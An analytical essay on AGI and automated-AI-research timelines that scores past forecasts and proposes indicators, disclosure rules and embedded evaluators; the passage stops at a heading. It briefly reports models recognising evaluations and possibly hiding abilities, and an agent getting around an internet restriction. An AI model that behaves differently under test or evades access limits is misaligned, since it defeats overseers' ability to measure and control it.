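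Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who worked at OpenAI, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in October 2025 that useful agents were about a decade away, partly because models can't keep learning as they work. Two months later, after trying new coding agents, he wrote that he had never felt so far behind as a programmer. He had clearly underestimated the tools, but his point about learning still holds. A new employee improves over months in a job, whereas a model starts each task with the same weights and whatever notes fit into its input. 80,000 Hours thinks more pretraining and longer inputs might make up for this. If they don't, the date depends on a discovery whose timing nobody can predict.

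Gary Marcus's objection to METR's 50% standard is part of a broader argument about reliability. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time and can't recover from a mistake finishes a 20-step job 82% of the time but a 200-step job only 13% of the time. It would need 99.9% reliability at each step to finish the longer job 82% of the time (our calculations). The same arithmetic supports the fast view, because every tenfold cut in errors allows projects ten times as long at the same success rate. An agent that notices its own mistakes can also do much better than these figures. The two sides therefore disagree about how quickly errors fall in work where nobody checks each step.

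The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor accept rapid gains in capability but expect the effects to come slowly. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish inventing AI methods from developing useful products and from adopting them, and argue that people and institutions limit how fast adoption can happen. A hospital, for example, has to test a system, decide who is liable for its errors and reorganise its staff. Changes like these could take decades across an economy. Malcolm Murray, a risk specialist quoted in Antena 3's *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând*, also expects the "enormous inertia" of the real world to delay a complete transformation of society.

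This argument is strong for jobs and economic growth but much weaker for AI research, because an AI company can give a new model to its own researchers as soon as training ends, without having to persuade regulators or customers. Hospitals could still adopt AI slowly, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect, even if SAR arrived in 2027.

### What divides the two camps

Some of the disagreement comes from comparing different milestones, since SAR is much narrower than AGI. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, also quoted by Antena 3, thinks the term AGI made more sense when AI could only play games like chess or Go.

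Different definitions don't fully explain why the forecasts disagree. TED-AI and the Forecasting Research Institute's AGI are both meant to cover almost all intellectual work. Lifland and colleagues give TED-AI roughly even odds within 14 months, while the institute's experts imply about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050. Even allowing for the survey's age and the institute's requirement that the system be on sale, the gap is very large.

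The forecast dates depend heavily on whether progress on checkable tasks carries over to other work. Naam calculates that the original *AI 2027* scenario overstates the length of real research tasks AI can do by a factor of more than 100. If task length doubles every four months, a constant 100-fold gap would delay a forecast by only about 27 months. The delay would be longer if the gap is widening, as Naam claims. For example, if task length for real work doubled every eight months instead of every four, seven more doublings would take 56 months instead of 28 (our calculations).

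The strength of feedback affects the forecast date for SAR less than the dates for later milestones. The trend in research taste puts SAR in 2027 even without any further speed-up from automation. For TED-AI to follow before 2028, AI would have to become expert at almost everything else within months, which would probably take a strong feedback loop. Someone who accepts the SAR forecast but expects diminishing returns or a shortage of chips could put TED-AI years later.

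METR's report was the biggest influence on the November forecasts, so trusting them also means trusting evidence that Anthropic has largely redacted. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes one sceptic who says the report "is missing too much". Naam cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. A reader who gives the report no weight would be left with something like the August forecasts, where Lifland's SAR date was about three years later than in November.

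Dropping the condition that nobody slows down can turn a likely event into an unlikely one. Suppose SAR has a 60% chance of arriving in 2027 if nobody slows down and a 10% chance if someone does, and that the chance of a slowdown is 30%. The overall probability is then 45% (0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 10%). These numbers are invented, but OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some work in 2026, so a slowdown is plausible.

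### Incentives and selection

Forecasting short timelines helps AI companies raise money. One start-up founder told Field and colleagues that the leading companies need "another $20 billion every year" and have to manage investors' expectations. But companies also have reasons to play down what their models can do, since alarming claims invite regulation. Their leaders see evidence that outsiders don't, so their forecasts deserve some weight. This is especially true of forecasts that include a probability and a definition, as Clark's did in May.

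Nonprofit groups have interests too. 80,000 Hours encourages readers to take up careers in reducing AI risk, and the AI Futures Project wants companies to pause or slow development. Both causes look more urgent if AGI is close. Both groups may well have taken up these causes because they already expected AGI soon, but an organisation built around a belief will find that belief hard to drop.

Among the sceptics, LeCun has founded a company that pursues a rival method, and Marcus has built a readership as a critic of language models. Academics outside AI companies may also be judging older models than the ones insiders use.

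Survey panels also have selection problems. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, its panel draws on AI scientists, industry leaders and policy researchers, many of whom have never worked on forecasting AGI. Superforecasters earned that title in tournaments on other subjects, where forecasters often do well by predicting that unprecedented events won't happen. The habit of predicting this way could make them slow to recognise a real break with the past, although their median date for AGI is three years earlier than the experts'.

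Most people who forecast AGI for a living already thought it might come soon when they started, and many of them know one another. Mother Jones describes the AI safety field as a small world and notes that Ajeya Cotra of METR is married to Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member who has warned of possible disaster within six months. The forecasts also build on one another. 80,000 Hours uses the AI Futures Project's projection of coding uplift, the AI Futures Project uses Davidson's model, and Davidson and Clark co-wrote the paper by Chan and colleagues. Several of the forecasts start from the same METR time horizons and Anthropic staff surveys, so their agreement on 2027 or 2028 is much weaker evidence than agreement among the same number of independent forecasts would be.

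## Scoring earlier forecasts

Many of the people who made the current forecasts have been forecasting AI for years. Most of their target dates are still in the future, and nobody can tell in 2026 whether a forecast for 2050 is wrong. But forecasters usually also predict earlier developments, such as how fast compute will grow or what score a model will reach by a certain month, and many of those predictions can now be checked.

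### What a fair score requires

Critics sometimes fault a forecast for a prediction it didn't contain. In a discussion at Second Thoughts, a critic of *AI 2027* cited an author's admission that AI propaganda had been less effective than feared. One of the scenario's authors replied that *AI 2027* hadn't really included AI propaganda by mid-2026, and pointed to an earlier scenario, *What 2026 Looks Like*.

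People also mistake the date in a scenario for the forecaster's median. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 10% chance of arriving in 2026, 20% in 2027, 12% in 2028 and 8% in 2029, and spreads the rest thinly over later years (invented figures). The most likely single year is 2027, but the median is the end of 2029. If the forecaster wrote a scenario in which AGI arrives in 2027, it would describe the most likely year, even though the forecaster thinks there is an 80% chance that AGI won't arrive then.

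When the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027* in April 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast for AGI was 2028 and Eli Lifland's was 2031. In *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026), the group complained that several newspapers had compared the year it had previously considered most likely with a new median, which made its change of mind look larger than it was.

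The group's current dates assume no substantial deliberate slowdown, so they would not be scored if the whole industry paused for a long time. But a pause can account for only about as much delay as it causes. A six-week delay to an Anthropic model, for example, doesn't explain why a forecast was a year too early.

The Brier score measures the accuracy of probability forecasts. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gave 20% to something that happened scores 0.64, and one who gave 60% scores 0.16. Unlikely things sometimes happen, so it takes many forecasts to separate skill from luck. AGI can arrive for the first time only once, so most of the evidence of forecasters' skill has to come from intermediate predictions.

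### Cotra's report of 2020

Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" report forecast the arrival of transformative AI, meaning AI with at least as large an effect as the Industrial Revolution. It estimated training needs from several comparisons with biology and gave a median date of about 2050.

In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Astral Codex Ten), Scott Alexander, a co-author of *AI 2027*, checked Cotra's report against more recent data from Epoch AI. Cotra was close on how much companies would spend and how quickly compute would get cheaper. But she expected algorithmic efficiency to improve by only about 30% a year, and Epoch AI estimates 3x a year. Effective compute grew 10.7x a year rather than the 3.6x she had forecast. By our calculation, her error on efficiency explains about three-quarters of that gap on a logarithmic scale.

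The report's compute range spans about twelve factors of ten. If compute grew 3.6x a year, crossing that range would take about 22 years. At 10.7x a year, it would take about 12 years (our calculation). Her model was more complicated, but this arithmetic shows how one wrong growth rate could move a date by a decade.

The efficiency estimate came mostly from a study of image classifiers. Between 2012 and 2019, the compute needed to match one early classifier fell 44-fold, halving about every 16 months. Cotra assumed slower progress for transformative AI, because researchers can aim directly at a fixed benchmark but not at a system nobody has built. She wrote that she had spent less time on the efficiency estimate than on any other main part of the model. Keeping only her most plausible comparison barely changes the result, although critics mostly attacked the stranger ones, such as a comparison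 with all the computation in animal brains throughout evolution.

Her model also gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as today's typical median forecast. Marius Hobbhahn, an AI safety researcher, had pointed out that the model was too confident because it used single values for uncertain quantities such as efficiency. Tom Davidson's later version of the model gives 2030 for AGI instead of 2043 when it uses Epoch AI's growth rates.

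Alexander describes Cotra's conclusion as twenty years too late. That judgment is premature, because AGI hasn't arrived and an effect as large as the Industrial Revolution could come years after it does. Her forecast of efficiency has failed, though. The AI Futures Project thinks forecasts based on the brain's computing power have a surprisingly good record overall, and praises Hans Moravec, Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg. But Kurzweil's date (2029) and Legg's (2028) are still to come, and Moravec's first date has passed. In 1988 he predicted human-level AI on supercomputers by 2010.

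### Aschenbrenner's essay of 2024

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published "Situational Awareness", an essay in which he called AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible". He used AGI to mean models that could do the work of an AI researcher or engineer, which is closer to SAR than to most definitions of AGI. *Situational Awareness a Two Year Scorecard* (2026) grades eight of his predictions as of mid-2026: three on track, one wrong, two open and two too early to judge.

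His forecasts of inputs have held up best. He expected chips and algorithms each to multiply effective compute by a little over three every year, or about tenfold together. An earlier audit by Nathan Delisle found this roughly right, though individual models were up to about three times above or below the trend. Investment grew even faster than he expected.

The other "on track" grade is generous. Aschenbrenner predicted that models would outpace college graduates across knowledge work by 2025 or 2026. The evidence is mostly benchmark scores, including 83% on a test of professional tasks, and a model can do well on separate tasks without being able to do a whole job.

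He was wrong that open-source models would fade, which he thought would give the United States a lasting lead. In mid-2026, the best ones were only three to six months behind the leading private models. A commenter argued that investors clearly still believe in the private companies' advantage. The scorecard's author replied that he would reopen the question if the gap exceeded about 18 months for two model generations in a row. Setting this threshold in advance makes it harder to change the rules later. The scorecard's author also disclosed that he runs a website based on the scorecard and that Claude did much of the research.

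The scorecard put revenue well behind Aschenbrenner's sketch of about $100 billion a year, but it used figures from the spring. On the autumn figures, Anthropic and OpenAI have together passed $100 billion, though neither has alone. The grade therefore depends on whether the sketch was for one company or the whole industry. The deadline for his main prediction is the end of 2027.

### A chief executive's prediction about code

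In March 2025 Dario Amodei of Anthropic said that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months and might be writing essentially all of it within twelve. The first deadline passed in September 2025 and the second in March 2026.

Amodei didn't specify whose code he meant, but the most favourable place to test his prediction is his own company, Anthropic. Claude's share of the code merged there didn't pass 80% until May 2026, so by that measure he missed both deadlines. But the share had been in the low single digits before February 2025, so anyone who expected little change would have been much further off.

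This fits a rule of thumb from Todd (2026), *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, which found that company leaders were slightly too optimistic over the previous 18 months, and that things they expected within six months usually took six to 18 months. Anthropic's prediction of powerful AI by early 2027 also dates from March 2025. If powerful AI takes one to three times as long as Anthropic predicted, it would arrive between early 2027 and late 2030 (our calculation), but nobody has tested the rule on predictions that far ahead.

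Redwood Research gives Anthropic some credit for predicting a date at all, but wishes the company had defined the milestone better and made intermediate predictions. Without intermediate predictions, outsiders have little to score until the deadline.

### Three gradings of *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* contains many dated predictions, and its authors have graded them by pace. If progress that takes six and a half months in the scenario takes ten months in reality, the pace is 65%.

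| Grading | What the authors compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | Predictions for 2025, averaged by category | About 65% of the scenario's pace |
| August 2026 | A revised set of predictions | 70% to 90%, with 75% as the working figure |
| November 2026 | How much AI speeds up progress, based on METR's report on Anthropic | Five months ahead of the scenario |

The February result depends on how the predictions are combined. Averaging all 15 individually gives 75%, and their median is 84%. But seven of the 15 were about compute, so the AI Futures Project preferred to average by category. Its *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* also reports that progress on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, was surprisingly slow compared with the scenario's forecast of 85% by mid-2025.

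In the scenario, AI advances rapidly between January and December 2027. At 65% of the scenario's pace, this advance would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. The authors moved it later, to mid-2028 through mid-2030, because they expected growth in compute and staff to slow.

The Second Thoughts critique noted that AI's contribution to research, or uplift, was at only 17% of the predicted level. It argued that the 65% mostly reflected benchmarks and data centres, which aren't direct evidence of what AI can do in practice. It also put revenue at 80% of the predicted level, but one of the scenario's authors replied that revenue had since passed that level.

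An AI Futures Project author thinks the uplift grade may be too harsh. When the group wrote *AI 2027*, METR had not yet published its trial in which AI slowed developers down, so the scenario's starting value for early 2025 was too high. By late 2025, the group thought uplift had grown a good deal during the year but had only just reached that starting value.

Part of the rise from 65% to 75% occurred because *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) dropped the benchmark predictions for mid-2025 and the compute predictions for late 2025. Removing old predictions makes sense for estimating the current pace, but it means the two percentages don't measure an acceleration between February and August.

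The November figure covers one quantity at one company. About 19 months had passed since publication, so five months ahead means about 126% of the scenario's pace (24 ÷ 19). In February, AI's contribution to research was one of the scenario's worst misses, and nine months later it was ahead of schedule. Part of that change may be a real acceleration, but part comes from replacing the authors' own estimates of uplift with METR's much more detailed evidence, most of which Anthropic redacted.

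Naam reaches nearly the opposite verdict because he compares the scenario with the length of real research tasks that AI completes inside OpenAI. By that measure, the scenario is far too optimistic. Both findings could be correct if AI speeds up research mostly by completing many short tasks.

### How the AI Futures dates moved

The table gives the two lead authors' medians for AI that matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive work.

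| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Main reasons for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 | |
| July and August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 | For Lifland, corrections to the model and METR's finding that AI slowed developers |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 | Slower progress than in the scenario, and early results from a new model |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 | The finished model |
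| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 | Faster growth in time horizons, and better coding agents |
| November 2026 | 2027 or 2028 | 2027 or 2028 | METR's report on Anthropic |

The April 2026 dates are calculated from a reported shift of about a year and a half. The last row uses a chart that Way Into AI describes, in which all the authors' dates fall between September 2027 and September 2028.

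The delay in 2025 had little to do with how AI performed that year. With typical settings, the new forecasting model put a superhuman coder (a somewhat stronger milestone than Automated Coder) five years later than the old model did. Two of those years came from expecting AI to help less before coding is fully automated. Slower growth in compute and staff, the need for experiment compute, and new parameter values each added one year. Only about 0.6 of a year came from time horizons growing more slowly than expected.

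New evidence did more to bring the dates forward in 2026. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the doubling time for time horizons from 5.5 months to four. He also lowered the 80% time horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years to one, a judgement based on how much Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him rather than on a measurement of how fast AI was improving.

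In August the group's dates moved only slightly, but its confidence grew. Kokotajlo was struck that extrapolating time horizons, coding uplift and revenue gave almost the same date. But he had guessed key values for all three, so their agreement was weaker evidence than it looked. Less than three months later, METR's report implied a speed-up that had less than a 4% chance even under his settings. If METR is right, that forecast has a Brier score of at least 0.92, close to the worst possible score of 1.

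The old version of the model exaggerated AI's early help with research. A 2025 correction addressed this mistake but went too far, judging by METR's evidence.

### Responsive or unstable

Good forecasters revise their forecasts when the evidence changes, but their revisions shouldn't be predictable. Anyone who expects to move a date earlier next year already has a reason to move it now. Lifland's recorded medians from 2021 to April 2025 were 2060, 2050, 2038, 2035, 2032 and 2031. All five revisions moved the date earlier, which suggests that he was reacting too slowly, though a run of surprises could produce the same pattern.

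The later reversals look more like instability. Kokotajlo held a median of 2027 from late 2022 to early 2025, pushed it back by nearly four years, and has now returned to roughly where he started. Wiblin (2026) describes a similar swing across the field, with expected dates moving earlier after the first reasoning models and then later in the second half of 2025.

Mowshowitz thinks many of the November revisions were overdue, because Anthropic and OpenAI had already been saying their research was speeding up. That is easier to say in hindsight, and forecasters were reasonable to give more weight to an outside investigation than to the companies' own claims.

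Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* describes a sensible way to handle surprises. Two coding models greatly exceeded its author's expectations, but he didn't see that alone as a strong reason to change his forecast, since some models are bound to be bigger improvements than others. He changed it after the next releases exceeded his expectations too.

### How the cautious forecasters did

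Cautious forecasters have also made large errors. Todd found that superforecasters and the general public underestimated the past 18 months of AI progress the most, while AI experts underestimated it less. He says he expected too little progress too. However, the period he scored included a burst of rapid progress, and the sceptics might have scored better over a period ending in late 2025.

The Forecasting Research Institute has acknowledged that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. That is a reason to discount the panel's near-term forecasts, but it doesn't prove that the panel's 2050 date for AGI is too late. The panel could underestimate benchmark scores and still be right that most jobs are much harder to automate than benchmark tasks.

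The Metaculus date for "weakly general" AI has moved later even though benchmark scores have risen. Developers have little commercial reason to build one system that passes all of the question's very different tests, so forecasters may be predicting when a developer will choose to build one as well as when it will become possible. Still, the Metaculus date of August 2028 is far earlier than the 2041 that Lifland gave for weakly general AI in 2020. In February 2026, Metaculus forecasters gave AGI an even chance of arriving by 2033. In July, their median for the "general" question was October 2032, so the spring's new models barely changed their view.

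### Where the errors fall

Forecasters have often underestimated benchmark gains. Lifland wrote in 2022 that he and the crowd had "badly underestimated" progress on two benchmarks, one of mathematics and one of general knowledge. The forecast of 85% on SWE-bench in 2025 is an exception, but it came from a deliberately fast scenario.

Forecasters have more often overestimated how quickly AI would change the world outside the companies. In the August grading, the biggest error was about how prominent AI would be in public opinion, where a survey showed no rise. The scenario also had China merging its AI projects by mid-2026, which did not happen. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* describes Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario as a garbled but basically reasonable history of the years that followed, though effective AI propaganda was among the predictions that failed. Developers can train a model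 to do well on a test within months, but they can't use more compute to speed up changes in public opinion or government.

Revenue doesn't fit this pattern, since it exceeded even the forecast in *AI 2027*. Customers will evidently pay for AI long before it transforms their work, so revenue is a poor measure of that transformation.

Scorecards also overrepresent predictions that are easy to measure. A grader can check a benchmark score or a data centre's size, but a reader of the *AI 2027* grading pointed out that nobody can really grade a claim that a model is "aligned" (reliably has the goals its developers intended) until something goes wrong. A forecaster could therefore score well while being wrong about the predictions that matter most.

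## Choosing indicators that would test the forecasts

AI companies now use their own models for much of their research. CSET notes that some observers see this as the start of the feedback loop Good described, while others see ordinary software tools in a process that people still run. More announcements about AI-written code won't show which group is right, because both expect them. An indicator is useful if the two groups expect different readings and the difference will appear within a year or two. It should also be hard for a company to improve the reading without improving what the indicator is meant to measure.

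### What the two views predict

In the table below, the fast view is that AI keeps speeding up AI research, roughly as Lifland and colleagues forecast in November. The slow view is that capability keeps rising at about its older rate, people remain the bottleneck in open-ended work, and growth in compute slows. Both views assume nobody deliberately slows development. The last column marks the predictions that come from a source or extend a source's trend, and the rest are our inferences.

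| Indicator | Fast view, end of 2027 | Fast view, end of 2028 | Slow view, end of 2027 | Slow view, end of 2028 | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year's rise in the best ECI score, including unreleased models | 25 points or more | 40 points or more | About 15 points | 10 to 15 points | The 15 extends Epoch AI's trend; the rest is inference |
| 50% time horizon on a new set of tasks | Over a working year | Too long to measure | Under a working month | About three months | METR's fastest and slowest trends, extended by arithmetic |
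| Share of AI research done without human help | Over 50% | Nearly all | Under 5% | Under 15% | Inference |
| Blind grades for AI-led papers on open-ended questions | Equal to specialists' papers | Better than specialists' papers | Usually rejected | Accepted less than half as often as specialists' papers | Inference |
| Efficiency gain per unit of experiment compute, compared with a year earlier | Down by a third | Level or rising | Down by two-thirds | Down by more than two-thirds | Inference |
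| Discovery rates outside AI | Faster progress on some long-running optimization problems | Faster progress on most of them | Faster only in software flaws and mathematics | Much the same | Slow view extends METR's August data; fast view is inference |
| Year's growth in the largest training run | 4x | 4x | 3x to 4x | As low as 1.5x | 4x is Epoch AI's trend; 1.5x comes from *Slowdown After 2028* |
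| Annualized revenue of the leading AI companies | Over $350 billion | Over $1 trillion | Under $250 billion | Under $400 billion | Fast view assumes yearly tripling from $100 billion; slow view is inference |

The improvement a company gets from each unit of experiment compute normally falls over time. If a company triples its experiment compute each year and its methods improve at a steady rate, each unit yields a third as much improvement as the year before. If AI doubled the rate of improvement over that year, each unit would still yield two-thirds as much. This indicator comes closest to measuring whether AI is speeding up research faster than research is getting harder, but only the companies have the data.

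Revenue and compute are much easier to check from outside, through audited accounts and satellite images, but they don't help much in telling the two views apart. Revenue could triple because customers like coding tools, even if the tools did little for AI research. The two views' compute predictions barely differ until 2028.

The share of research done without human help best distinguishes the competing views, but it is also the easiest indicator to redefine. In their forecasting report, Sarma and colleagues suggest that planners revisit longer timelines once AI has "substantially automated" more than half of AI research. In the Anthropic chart that Naam discussed, Claude collaborated on or led more than 90% of tasks but completed none autonomously. Anthropic has either passed that threshold or is far from it, depending on how one reads "substantially".

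Blind grading of papers may be the best value. In the test by Kirgis and colleagues, reviewers knew that AI had written the papers. Someone could repeat the test with ten unpublished questions and put the human and AI papers into the same format before review. At $3,000 of model credits per paper, the AI's work would cost $30,000 plus chips, and the reviewers' time would cost more.

Todd would watch Anthropic's capability index more closely than Epoch AI's. His best guess is that Anthropic's contains more coding and agent tasks, which matter more for a feedback loop, while Epoch AI's depends more on mathematics at the top end. To decide whether a trend has changed, Epoch AI fits several curves to the earlier data and checks which best predicts later data that the fit didn't use. This is a fairer test than comparing how well the curves fit the earlier data, because a more flexible curve can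 always match the past more closely.

Some discoveries are also poor tests of the forecasts, because people who hold the slow view can easily accept them. In Cunningham and Rush's August data for METR, reported flaws in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, rose from 6 in all of 2025 to 39 by August 5, 2026, but companies were spending heavily on the search for flaws. Mathematical discoveries no longer help decide between the views either. Mowshowitz's *AI #196* reports that Claude and Levent Alpoge have proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem from 1859, but the slow view that 80,000 Hours considers strongest already allows for superhuman mathematics.

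Optimization problems with long records of progress are more informative. The chess program Stockfish, for example, has gained about 50 rating points a year on fixed hardware since 2013. Cunningham and Rush found no clear acceleration in any of the seven such problems they looked at. This puzzled them because AI had done so well on individual optimization tasks. Finding a better training method is also an optimization problem, so if progress sped up on several of these problems at the same time, that would be hard to reconcile with the slow view.

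### Updating on a reading

Suppose a forecaster gives the fast view a 40% chance and the slow view 60%. She decides in advance to watch whether the best ECI score rises by at least 25 points in 2027. She gives this a probability of 0.7 if the fast view is right and 0.2 if the slow view is right. If it happens, Bayes' rule gives

P(fast view) = (0.4 × 0.7) / (0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.2) = 0.28 / 0.40 = 70%

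If the score rises by less, the same rule with 0.3 and 0.8 lowers her probability for the fast view to 20%. The size of the update depends on the ratio between the two probabilities. If she thought high revenue had a probability of 0.8 under the fast view and 0.6 under the slow one, seeing it would raise her probability for the fast view only from 40% to 47%.

A second favourable reading is weaker evidence if it has the same cause as the first. If time horizons also grew quickly, and she treated that as independent evidence of the same strength, her probability for the fast view would rise from 70% to 89%. But better coding would raise both measures. Suppose that, once the index has jumped, long time horizons have a probability of 0.9 under the fast view and 0.75 under the slow one. Her probability should then rise only to 74%.

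These probabilities are invented, and a real forecaster would also need a third possibility, such as the pace doubling only briefly. Writing the numbers down beforehand is still worthwhile, because after a surprise almost everyone can find a reason why their view had allowed for it.

### How readings go wrong

An indicator can stop working before its deadline. Sarma and colleagues report that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release, so one chosen today may be useless by the end of 2028. It would probably saturate sooner if the fast view were right, which is when forecasters would need it most. Sarma and colleagues recommend tests with new questions every month and hidden test sets kept outside the companies. Someone would also have to run older models on each new test to tell whether a higher score came from a better model or an easier test.

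Models can also recognize that they are in a test. For a November 2026 note listed by METR, researchers had AI agents explore 19 alignment tests and 36 capability tests. Recent models were increasingly able to tell the two kinds apart, often by noticing that an environment looked fake or that a task was a trap. This mainly threatens tests of behaviour, but a model could use the same clues to hide an ability. Even without such behaviour, it is "very difficult" to make results informative outside the settings of the test, Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). Records of real work avoid the problem of fake environments, but companies control those records.

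Selective publication weakens evidence even when every published figure is true. Suppose a company tracks three independent measures and publishes only the most favourable one. If each measure has a 0.7 probability of looking good under the fast view and 0.2 under the slow one, as above, at least one will look good with probability 0.97 under the fast view and 0.49 under the slow one. The forecaster who started at 40% should move to 57%, not 70% (our calculation). Agreeing in advance on what to publish would prevent this loss of information.

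Measures also get worse when they become targets. In November, OpenAI published the perplexity of its base models over time, urged other developers to do the same, and proposed perplexity as a measure for pacing the industry. Perplexity is another way to express pretraining loss. A loss of 1.8 corresponds to a perplexity of about 6 (e^1.8 ≈ 6), which means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among six equally likely tokens. Comparisons require the same text and a correction for how each model splits it into tokens, but perplexity doesn't saturate the way exam scores do.

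If an agreement limited how fast perplexity could fall, a company could stay within the limit and put more effort into reinforcement learning, whose effects perplexity largely doesn't measure. Managers could also meet a target for automation share by giving AI many small, easy tasks.

### When a slow year is a choice

Progress in 2027 could be slow because methods stop improving or because companies decide to wait. Both were plausible at the end of 2026. *Path to Astra* says OpenAI paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks in August and held back its largest planned run until August 28. The Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI paused more training of its most capable models in September, after an agent got around an internet restriction. In November, Anthropic announced a six-week delay to its next pretraining run.

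Support for a slowdown is poor evidence that one is under way. On September 12, Dario Amodei called on the industry to slow down. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, according to The Indian Express, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang and President Trump disagreed. ETV Bharat points out that he made the call while METR, working at Anthropic, was finding that the company had roughly doubled its pace.

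A long pause could hide an acceleration. A company that worked at twice the old pace for six months and then stopped for six would finish the year with the same gain as one that had never sped up. Someone who looked only at the index's yearly rise would conclude that the slow view was right.

The forecaster in the earlier example can allow for this. Suppose a 25-point rise in a year with a long pause has a probability of only 0.2 under the fast view and 0.1 under the slow one. If the index then rises by less than 25 points, her probability for the fast view should fall from 40% to 37%, rather than to 20% as it would have without a pause (our calculation).

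How a pause affects an indicator depends on what the pause stops. If a company delays a release but keeps training, an index that includes unreleased models will still show the progress. If the company stops large training runs but lets researchers continue small experiments, improvements will accumulate and the next model may make an unusually large jump. Forecasters should therefore record what stopped and for how long, and wait for the first model after the pause before judging the trend.

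A company could also present a delay as caution when it has run short of money or chips, or when its latest training run failed. If progress slowed too at developers that didn't pause, a technical limit becomes more likely. If the company moved its chips to paying customers, it may have had commercial reasons for the delay.

### Reporting from inside the companies

In their October paper on recursive self-improvement, Sarma and colleagues list three things that no leading developer reports systematically: how much research AI does, how much compute goes to experiments that AI directs, and how much of each model's improvement comes from AI's ideas. The third would be the most informative but also the hardest to measure, because a successful method often combines several people's suggestions with an AI's.

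*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 measures and assesses how practical each would be. Companies could fairly easily report how they divide compute among activities, what share of research spending goes to compute instead of staff, and which actions AI may take without human approval. A longer list of permitted actions would show that a company trusted AI more, but it wouldn't prove that AI was doing good research. Software that tracks researchers' time would reveal more about whether they were designing experiments or just checking AI's work, but it raises privacy problems.

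Some of this information is commercially sensitive. Chan, Padarath and colleagues suggest that companies report it confidentially to governments, possibly with industry totals made public. Totals give limited protection when there are so few companies. If three developers contribute to a total, each can subtract its own figure and learn the combined figure for its two rivals. Publishing after a delay would help, but a forecaster might then learn about an acceleration six months late.

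Companies may also fear being the only one to disclose, which is why Sarma and colleagues describe monitoring as a collective-action problem in their forecasting report. Naam thinks companies could instead compete to be the most open. He points out that OpenAI published month-by-month success rates on its own research tasks in September, Google DeepMind followed with similar figures for a single period, and OpenAI released a longer series in November. OpenAI changed its method for the November release, so forecasters would need the old results recalculated with the new method.

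*Preparing for Automated AI R&D*, from the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, proposes that Congress require companies to disclose how they manage the risks of automated research. It also proposes at least $84 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government body that evaluates AI. That works out to about 0.12% of Anthropic's annualized third-quarter revenue, so cost is a weak objection to this part of the proposal. One of the institute's criteria for its 23 measures is that they shouldn't systematically disadvantage more cautious companies. Voluntary disclosure could disadvantage them, because the most open company would give its rivals information and attract the most criticism.

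### Outside assessors

Another option is to let outsiders work inside the companies. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models. METR stated that the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise. By contrast, its later report on Anthropic's pace, which involved evidence about how to build better models faster, had heavy redactions.

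Amodei promised to host "embedded" evaluators with access like an employee's, and Sam Altman then promised the same at OpenAI. On November 16, OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of groups but says the terms fall short of Altman's promise. Apollo will have six people inside OpenAI for four months. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how the removals affect its conclusions. Apollo can publish claims based on what employees said only if OpenAI formally confirms them or independent evidence supports them.

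Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo can meet, and that Transluce can see only models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved in advance. These restrictions matter, but the scope of the assessments is a more basic problem for forecasting. The first ones cover alignment and safeguards, so even complete access wouldn't produce an estimate of OpenAI's pace unless the assessors were also asked for one.

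Anthropic's first embedded evaluator, Accenture, has a different weakness: its commercial ties to Anthropic. Anthropic chose Accenture and will pay it directly for the work, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Anthropic and Accenture already run a joint business group, and a group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant commercial dealings with the companies they assess.

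The companies' worry about leaks is reasonable, since an evaluator could take a valuable method to a rival. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) describes two possible protections. Company staff could watch the evaluators work, and evaluators could be barred from working at two companies at once. Employees might be less frank if they were watched, and the ban would make it harder to compare companies. People familiar with the talks told Reuters that, as of October 5, Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over publication. Anthropic said this didn't accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it wasn't seeking approval over full reports.

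To measure pace, an assessor could publish a few ratios, such as this year's efficiency gain divided by last year's, or the share of the gain that remains when researchers use an older model. A rival would learn from these that faster progress was possible, but not how to achieve it.

### Trials with researchers

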